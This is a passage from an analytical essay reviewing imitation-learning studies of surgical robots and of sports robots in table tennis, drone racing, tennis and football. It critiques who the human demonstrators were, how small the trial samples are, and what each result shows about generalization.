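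Only two people, both research assistants with no clinical role, gave these demonstrations. A surgical resident had trained them, and one of them recorded 31 of the 34 gallbladders. Yet Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the robot was trained by watching "expert surgeons", and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gallbladder recordings to "expert operators". The assistants were experienced, so "expert operators" may be fair. But a robot trained on their demonstrations can't show whether a machine can learn an elite surgeon's skill.

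### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, used these recordings to train two networks. Every three seconds, a planning network uses the five latest endoscope images to choose the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also predicts whether the robot needs to correct a mistake and, if so, picks a correction, such as moving the left gripper closer. The other network turns the chosen instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

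SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In one example on the project page, the robot aims a clip at both tubes at once, then moves back and clips only one. Without these corrections, errors would probably have compounded and ruined most of the operations.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the study, reports that the planning network chose the right task 97% of the time and correctly predicted whether the robot needed a correction 95% of the time. It chose the right correction from 18 options only 70% of the time. A wrong choice needn't be final, because the network chooses again three seconds later. People still had to load the clips and change the instruments.

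*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also describes a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon. The robot's movements were shorter and smoother, but the robot was nearly 41% slower. Slowness alone can make movement smoother. *Jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, is one measure of roughness, and for a given path it falls with the cube of the time taken. If the robot had followed the same path as the surgeon in 1.41 times the time, its jerk would have been lower by a factor of 2.8.

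The comparison with the surgeon also can't show that the robot outperformed its demonstrators, because the robot had learned from the research assistants. The researchers had modified the robot's instruments so that they didn't clip or cut. This let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs, but left no surgical results to compare.

### From practice pads to real tissue

Practice pads are easier to obtain than organs, but a policy trained on them may fail on anything that looks different. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, tested whether videos of surgery could help. Such videos are plentiful but usually lack a record of the robot's movements, so the researchers estimated them with software that adjusted a computer model of the instrument until it matched each image. They then treated the change in position between images as the action. The estimated positions were off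 by an average of 6.3 mm for the needle holder and 9.5 mm for the scissors. An error that stays the same from one image to the next cancels out when the change is calculated, which may be why the rough estimates were still useful.

In the first task, the robot had to pick up a needle. Chen and colleagues recorded 1,000 demonstrations on a practice pad but don't say who steered the robot, how many people did, or whether they were surgeons. They took 500 video clips, mainly from public collections of da Vinci surgery. The table shows successes out of 20 trials for ACT, a standard policy that uses action chunking.

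| Training data | Practice pad | Pig liver and gallbladder | Chicken breast with fake blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 pad demonstrations | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 pad demonstrations | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 pad demonstrations and 500 videos, with all video movements set to zero | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 500 pad demonstrations and 500 videos | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| The same, plus the needle's starting position and direction | 18 | 13 | 8 |

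The policy trained on 1,000 pad demonstrations was almost perfect on the pad but never succeeded on pig tissue. A policy trained on 500 of those demonstrations and 500 videos succeeded on pig tissue ten times out of 20. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because both policies trained on 1,000 examples. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because if the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would arise less than once in 1,000 such comparisons.

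Chen and colleagues suggest that extra pad demonstrations may even make a policy more specialized to the pad, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they doubled the pad data, total successes on the two kinds of tissue fell from 17 to 10 in 120 trials across the three types of policy they tested, which could be chance.

The version with zero movements was meant to separate the effect of seeing varied images from that of learning the estimated movements. Averaged over the three types of policy and both kinds of tissue, it raised success by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 points when the policy also learned the movements. But unlike a missing label, a zero trains the policy to stay still when it sees real tissue, so this control may underestimate how much the images alone help.

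The second task was cutting one of the gallbladder's tubes. Adding 700 videos to 700 demonstrations on an artificial gallbladder raised ACT's score on normal pig gallbladders from 3 to 14 out of 20. The videos came from *ImitateCholec*, so they showed similar organs and the same two research assistants. Chen and colleagues didn't test a policy trained on 1,400 artificial-gallbladder demonstrations, because extra pad data hadn't helped in the needle task.

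The score rose from three to ten on abnormal gallbladders, in which the duct and artery had switched places or still had tissue covering them. Hansen and colleagues had excluded about 10% of their organs for other abnormalities, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct, so the videos contained no examples of those.

### Pooling recordings from many robots

Open-H-Embodiment pools 780 hours of recordings, of which 499 show operations on patients, nearly all of them with one type of robot. Nelson and colleagues describe the collection by hours, institutions and robots rather than by the number of people operating the robots. They started with a general-purpose robot model, trained it on the collection to produce GR00T-H, and then adapted GR00T-H to each task with a smaller set of recordings.

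On a practice pad, GR00T-H completed a whole stitch, from picking up the needle to tying the knot, in five of 20 attempts. Three other models, including the one GR00T-H started from, completed none. GR00T-H completed the needle handover in all 20 attempts but drove the needle successfully in only 12.

Nelson and colleagues also tested GR00T-H on pork belly, but they tested each of the 29 steps of a suture separately, ten times. The average success rate was 64%. The robot always picked up the needle, but it succeeded in only two of ten attempts at one thread-cutting step and three of ten at another. Ten of the harder steps had success rates between 20% and 80%. If the steps were independent and the robot couldn't retry, its chance of completing those ten alone in a row would be about one in 4,500.

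With an unfamiliar wound and different lighting, GR00T-H averaged 54% on parts of a stitch, compared with 30% for the model it started from and 5% for ACT. It also beat its starting model on three types of surgical robot. However, Open-H-Embodiment already included all three types, and the team gave GR00T-H between 22 minutes and six hours of new recordings for each robot. The experiment shows that pooled data help a model adapt to a robot, but it did not test whether the model can operate a robot it has never trained on.

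### Appendectomies in live rabbits

Surgeons do most keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments, which don't record their own motion. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached small sensors to the instruments to measure their angle, their depth in the body and how far the jaws were open. They collected 849 demonstrations of appendix removal, totaling 135 minutes, from four live rabbits. They mention a surgeon but don't report the surgeon's experience or whether other surgeons took part.

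Because a rabbit has only one appendix, most of the demonstrations were rehearsals without electric current. Only the last recording from each animal showed the surgeon cutting the tissue, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations contained a real cut.

The researchers then tested the policy on four other rabbits. In each, the surgeon placed the instruments, handed control to the policy and pressed a key to advance it through four phases: approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. The surgeon could take over at any time. The policy moved both robot arms and switched on the cutting current.

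It completed the operation in three rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit on the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week.

The researchers had trained software to recognize the phase from video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as guessing among four phases would. The surgeon therefore still made the important judgement of when the robot could safely go on.

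Yee and colleagues also tested whether training first on cadavers helped. Two surgeons had recorded 533 demonstrations on two rabbit cadavers. The researchers took a policy trained on those recordings and an untrained one, and trained copies of each on 25%, 50% or 100% of the live-animal recordings. All six resulting policies passed the same checks, and the cadaver training clearly reduced prediction error only when the policy had 25% of the live-animal recordings.

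Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue needs demonstrations on live tissue. But they made this comparison on recordings, without operating on more rabbits. The two sets of recordings also differed in the sensors and cutting instrument used, not just the tissue.

### Robots that assist a surgeon

In another approach, the surgeon operates and the robot assists. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a low-cost arm to grasp the loose thread after each stitch and pull it tight. One person recorded all 160 demonstrations to keep the style of movement consistent. Wang and colleagues don't say whether that person was a surgeon.

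Four types of policy were tested on grasping a thread that someone held still. The best, $\pi_0$, grasped it in 15 of 20 trials, and the worst, ACT, in 10. Most failures came from misjudging depth. When a surgeon sewed artificial skin with the robot's help, the two completed 92% of the stitches.

Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, had a robot control the camera during complete kidney removals in live pigs. Their software recognized what was happening in the operation, estimated where the surgeon was likely to look, and applied decision rules based on expert practice, rather than cloning an assistant's movements. The robot gave steadier and better views than human assistants. It also worked with surgeons of different experience levels, which is encouraging for a robot that has to help people it hasn't worked with before.

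### Choosing a policy before operating

Trials on real tissue are slow. Zbinden and colleagues point out that researchers need ethical approval, have to reset the scene by hand after each attempt, and often have only one robot. Measuring how well a policy predicts held-out demonstrations is much easier, but Yee and colleagues found that the worse policy can get the better score.

The researchers compared 31 designs in a simulated rabbit abdomen, running each one 16 times. When they let training change more of the network that processes images, prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which the robot strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%. In another test, a policy trained on sensor signals that were out of step by about a third of a second predicted the demonstrations better than one trained on corrected signals. But it lifted the appendix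 safely in 19% of runs, compared with 81% for the policy trained on corrected signals.

One of the designs, GR00T-H, never closed an instrument's jaws on the tissue. The comparison was somewhat unfair to it, because the best design received the current phase as an input and GR00T-H didn't. The best design's 81% success rate may also be partly luck, since it was the highest of 31 results, each based on only 16 runs.

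Zbinden and colleagues built a different kind of simulator by training a video model on recordings from a surgical robot. The model takes a starting image and a policy's movements and generates the video that should follow. Another network then classifies the attempt as a success or failure. The simulated results correlated strongly with those of real trials on a practice pad, and early results for gallbladders were promising. The simulator could save time by eliminating weak policies, but it may be unreliable for events missing from its training videos, such as sudden bleeding. Zbinden and colleagues still consider real trials an essential final check.

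### Which kinds of generalization the trials tested

The table gives a range for each robot's true success rate, assuming that the trials were independent.

| Robot and task | Demonstrators | Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRT-H, clipping and cutting in pig gallbladders | Two research assistants | 8 of 8 | 63–100% |
| ACT trained with videos, picking up a needle on pig tissue | Not stated for the pad recordings | 10 of 20 | 27–73% |
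| GR00T-H, whole stitch on a pad | Many, number not given | 5 of 20 | 9–49% |
| Rabbit appendectomy | At least one surgeon | 3 of 4 | 19–99% |
| $\pi_0$, grasping a thread | One operator | 15 of 20 | 51–91% |

SRT-H would need 299 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than 1% of operations. Some of the intervals may also be too narrow. For example, Chen and colleagues report the number of trials but not the number of organs, so their effective sample size may be well below 20.

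These studies tested generalization to a new setting more thoroughly than the other three senses. They tested robots on new organs, in new lighting and in live animals, and performance often fell sharply when the training data contained nothing similar. Several also tested new attempts in a familiar setting, where the policies usually did best.

The evidence is mixed on whether these policies transfer to new equipment. The rabbit policy was trained on recordings of hand-held instruments and worked on robot arms, probably because the recordings described how the instrument tips moved, and robot arms could reproduce that motion. GR00T-H, by contrast, needed new recordings for every robot.

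None of the studies tested whether a policy matched the behaviour of a surgeon left out of its training data. SRT-H learned mostly from one research assistant, and its success on eight gallbladders doesn't show whether surgeons would place the clips in the same positions. Researchers could test this by asking several surgeons to clip similar organs and checking whether the robot's choices differ from the surgeons' more than the surgeons' differ from one another.

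## Matches between machines and athletes

The surgical robots learned by copying people. In table tennis and drone racing, machines have beaten elite competitors without copying their movements. Humanoid robots that copy athletes' movements still play far below the athletes' level.

A machine's win over an athlete means little unless we know what people contributed to the machine. They may have supplied actions for it to copy, starting situations for its training, or a style of movement, or they may only have competed against it.

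### A table tennis robot that beat professionals

Ace is a robot arm with eight joints, two of which slide it around its end of the table. Dürr and colleagues at Sony AI described it in *Nature* in 2026. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), nine ordinary cameras locate the ball 200 times a second. Three event-based sensors, which register changes in brightness rather than taking whole pictures, measure the ball's spin up to 700 times a second by tracking its markings.

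Ace's policy learned its strokes through reinforcement learning in a simulator, partly by playing against itself. During training, a second network, the critic, evaluated how well the policy was doing. The critic had perfect information about the simulated ball, while the policy received only the kind of sensor readings available in a real match. Dürr hadn't expected this to work, but the policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path. Ace's serves came from a separate computer search for motions that gave the ball high speed and spin.

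Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* explains that the simulated training started from situations taken from recordings of human play. The recordings therefore helped determine which balls the policy practised against, but the policy learned on its own how to return them.

Ace tends to hit the ball earlier after the bounce than people do, even when moving back from the table would work better. Dürr told Sony AI that this habit "just emerged" and that the team doesn't particularly like it.

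### How much a few matches can show

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals who played in the Japanese professional league. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) defines "elite" players as those with more than ten years of active experience and an average of 20 hours of training a week. This criterion is much stricter than the JIGSAWS criterion for surgeons, but both measure practice rather than results.

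Ace won three of its five matches against the elite players. It lost both matches against the professionals, though it took one game from them. If its true chance of beating an elite player were $p$, its chance of winning at least three matches out of five would be

$$10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

A robot that wins about 15% of its matches has a 2.5% chance of winning three or more out of five, and one that wins 95% has about a 2.5% chance of winning three or fewer. The exact 95% interval for Ace's win rate therefore runs from 15% to 95%, so the result is consistent with a robot that usually loses to such players and with one that almost always beats them.

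The later matches give more evidence. Between February and April 2026, Ace faced eight professionals and beat seven of them at least once, as Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports. They included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and Miu Hirano, who has been as high as fifth. Three of the seven had no current world ranking. The scores add up as follows:

| Opponents | Matches won by Ace | 95% interval for the win rate |
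|---|---|---|
| Four women | 13 of 14 | 66–100% |
| Four men | 4 of 10 | 12–74% |
| All eight | 17 of 24 | 49–87% |

These intervals treat the matches as independent, but several were against the same person, so the effective sample size is closer to eight than to 24. Fourteen of the matches were internal assessments without external umpires. Ace won seven of the other ten.

When they first played Ace, its opponents also had to work out an unfamiliar player during a short, best-of-three match, while the robot had already trained on professionals' shots. A season of repeated matches would show whether people learn to beat it.

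World rankings don't predict Ace's results against the men well. Ace lost all three matches to Ono, whose best ranking is 296th, but won both against Okano, whose best is 179th. Those sessions were two weeks apart, so changes to the robot might explain the difference. The two men's playing styles might also explain it. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a stronger serve or more power could break through its defence.

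### Advantages that aren't copied skill

Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds to respond to what it senses, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 0.4 metres in the first interval and 4.6 metres in the second, which is longer than the table. People have to compensate by anticipating shots, for example by reading an opponent's swing. A robot that responds in 20 milliseconds can win with much less anticipation.

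John Billingsley, who helped to start robot table tennis contests in 1983, praised the achievement but said Sony had "used sledgehammer techniques" and that a human with two eyes would struggle against so many cameras. *Meet 'Ace,' the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) also quotes Michael Spranger, president of Sony AI, who says the team kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's. He says it would have been easy to build a machine that simply hit the ball faster than anyone could return it.

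People had physical advantages too. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that professionals in the 2025 matches exploited Ace's limited reach and speed and its trouble with deceptive shots. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace returned more than 75% of balls with spin of up to 450 radians a second, or about 72 revolutions a second. That is less than half of the 160 or more revolutions a second that occur in top-level play. Even in 2026, Ace couldn't match the professionals' heaviest spin.

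Between the two series, the engineers fitted stronger motors, removed more than 4 kg from the robot, sped up ball detection, enlarged the networks and improved the simulator. They also added a reward for getting into position early and trained the policy on shots from its earlier opponents. Because they made these changes together, the matches can't show how much of the improvement came from training on better players' shots. The team could find out by retraining the new system without the professionals' shots. They could also delay Ace's sensor readings by 210 milliseconds to see how well it plays with human reaction times.

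### Drone racing

An earlier result in drone racing was similar. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. The 95% interval for its win rate is 39% to 79%, again assuming independent races. Swift learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and the pilots served only as opponents in the races.

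Swift responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for the pilots. It also had onboard motion sensors, whereas the pilots watched a video feed from the ground and couldn't feel the drone accelerate. However, their video refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Swift was fast enough to beat champions but less reliable at finishing. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision, and in the other two it was slower.

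In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It too had learned by reinforcement learning, and it saw the course through a single forward-facing camera. A knockout contest has only a few races, so the result is better evidence that a drone can beat champions than of how often it would.

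### Fitting a player's movements to a robot

Humanoid robots depend more on human movement. *FMP* (2026), a study of humanoid control, divides sports robots into three groups. Some use no motion data, some plan strokes and carry them out by imitating or adapting human motion, and some learn the task with a reward that encourages them to move like people.

Because a robot's body differs from a player's, engineers begin with *retargeting*, which converts the player's pose at each moment into joint angles the robot can reach. The converted movement may still make the robot fall over, so the engineers train a policy in a simulator to follow the movement as closely as possible while staying upright. They then use a reward to teach the robot when and how to use the movement.

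The Unitree G1, the robot used in most of these studies, is 1.35 metres tall, about 72% of the height of a 1.88-metre player. If it copied that player's swing to scale and at the same tempo, its racket would move at only 72% of the speed because of the size difference alone.

*Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called LATENT. The researchers recorded five amateur players for five hours in an area of three by five metres. The players performed fragments such as a forehand, a backhand or a sideways shuffle, rather than playing matches. Reinforcement learning taught the robot to combine these fragments to return a ball.

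To keep the robot's movements human, the researchers limited how far it could stray from the recordings. They compressed the movements into a code $z$, which another network turns into joint commands. In situation $s$, the policy chooses a number $a$ for each part of the code, and the robot uses

$$z=\mu(s)+\lambda\,\sigma(s)\tanh(a)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the typical code for that situation and $\sigma(s)$ is the code's standard deviation. Because $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no part of the code can move more than $\lambda$ standard deviations from its typical value. The robot therefore has little freedom in situations where the recorded movements vary little.

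Motion capture recorded the racket wrist too inaccurately to use, so the policy controlled that wrist directly and learned its movements from the reward instead. In simulation, the robot landed 96.5% of its forehand returns within 2.5 metres of the target. Removing the wrist corrections lowered this to 82.4%. Removing the limit on $z$ lowered it only to 93.1%, but made the robot's movements much jerkier. The robot therefore learned the footwork and the general shape of the stroke from the amateurs, and much of its control over where the ball went from trial and error.

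In 20 rallies with people, the real robot landed 90.9% of its forehands and 77.8% of its backhands in court, which corresponds to 17 of 20 returns. Its returns missed their targets by more than three metres on average. Zhang and colleagues say that reaching a professional level may require training against other players, since returning balls to set targets is very different from playing a match.

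### A champion's style without a champion's results

Another team took its robot's movements from some of the world's best players. *Towards Professional Tennis Styles for Humanoid Robots with Adaptive Motion Planning* (2026) describes AdaPT, which learned from more than 5,000 short broadcast clips each of Rafael Nadal, Roger Federer and Novak Djokovic. Software reconstructed each player's body in three dimensions, and the team fitted the movements to the robot. The team kept each player's movements separate to avoid averaging incompatible techniques.

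In simulation, the team compared AdaPT, which imitates a champion's movements, with a policy that learned from reward alone. The reward-only policy hit 97% to 99% of rally balls, and AdaPT hit 92% to 96%. But AdaPT moved much more like the champion, with a distance from the player's movements of about 6, compared with about 300 for the reward-only policy.

In LATENT, reward alone taught the robot nothing useful, so whether a robot needs human movements probably depends on the simulator and the reward. In AdaPT, a policy trained to serve from reward alone "succeeded" with only one player's serve, Nadal's, by keeping the racket attached to the ball. Even with recordings to follow, a policy rewarded mainly for striking the ball could neglect the backswing, so AdaPT gave extra weight to matching the player's pose at its deepest point.

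A machine fed a real robot 25 balls on each side for each of the three styles. Based on the published percentages, the robot hit about 77 of the 150 balls and sent about 31 of those over the net. With Nadal's forehand, it got about three of 25 balls over. The team attributes the failures to errors in following the planned movement and in predicting the ball's path, particularly after the bounce. The prediction model ignored spin, although Nadal is well known for his heavy spin.

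*ATHLETE* (2026), another humanoid tennis system, hit 53 of 60 balls and sent 30 of them over the net. Its longest rally was five rounds with a novice and eight with a professional. The longer rally doesn't necessarily mean the robot played better, because a professional can place the ball where it is easy to return.

The same difficulty affects the best-known humanoid tennis match. On 22 August 2026, a robot from Galbot, a company that helped develop LATENT, played the former champion Zheng Jie in Beijing. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) describes the robot returning forehands, backhands and slices, falling on its back while chasing a high ball, and getting up within seconds. The article doesn't give a score or describe the training. Libertad Digital's *Hito de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports more than 100 consecutive exchanges with human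 athletes at the event. A rally that long shows impressive control but also suggests the athletes were helping to keep the ball in play.

### From football drills to self-play

Robots can also use human movements as a temporary guide. In OpenDriveLab's *RoboNaldo*, a robot first learned to follow a single recorded kick, then adapted it to different balls and targets through reinforcement learning. From three metres away, its free kicks missed the target by an average of 0.73 metres. Its hardest shots reached 13.1 metres a second, or 59% to 71% of the reported speed of professionals' shots.

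The person whose movements are recorded to train a robot doesn't have to be an athlete. Boston Dynamics worked with a football player on one spectacular kick for its Atlas robot, but an engineer wore the motion-capture suit for many of the drills and basic kicks, according to the company's *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move*.

Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes how Skild AI trained its S1 model in two stages. S1 first practised drills such as dribbling and kicking, each with its own reward and a human reference. It then played more than 140 years of simulated football against recent versions of itself, with scoring goals as the objective and no further demonstrations. During this stage it learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle.

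Skild says the resulting policy can play against people on a real robot, but it has not yet released match results or detailed methods. Comparing S1 with a policy trained by self-play without the drills would show how much the human references mattered. The references may have made S1 a better player, or they may only have helped it learn more quickly to stay upright and reach the ball.

### What a win shows about the athletes' skill

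| System | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ace | Situations to start from, and later opponents' shots | Won 17 of 24 matches against eight professionals |
| Swift | Opposition | Won 15 of 25 races against three champions |
| LATENT | Fragments of movement from five amateurs | 17 good returns in 20 rallies |
| AdaPT | The styles of three champions | Hit about half of the balls from a machine |
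| Skild S1 | References for drills | Plays against people, no scores published |

Ace and Swift, the two systems that beat elite competitors, used the least data on human movement. But their bodies were built or chosen for their sport, and a humanoid also has to keep its balance, so their wins don't show that copying athletes holds robots back. Neither machine learned only by imitation, so the wins aren't examples of transcendence either. They are closer to AlphaGo Zero's wins, and they show that reinforcement learning can also beat experts in a physical sport when engineers have an accurate simulator and a clear score.

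A win also can't show that a machine has learned what its opponents know. Athletes with quite different techniques achieve similar results, and a machine with faster reactions can win in ways no athlete could. To find out whether Ace had learned Hirano's skill, researchers would have to compare its choices with hers in rallies left out of its training. They would also have to hide her swing from Ace to see whether it relies on the cues she would use. A robot that passed both tests could still lose to her because it was too slow.

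Athletes may now begin to learn from machines. Kinjiro Nakamura, a former Olympic player, watched Ace play a shot he had thought impossible and concluded that a person might manage it too. Hirano said she could learn from aspects of Ace's play. She noticed that it gets into position early and stops before it hits, which makes the shot hard to predict. A player could practise this, though with human reaction times.
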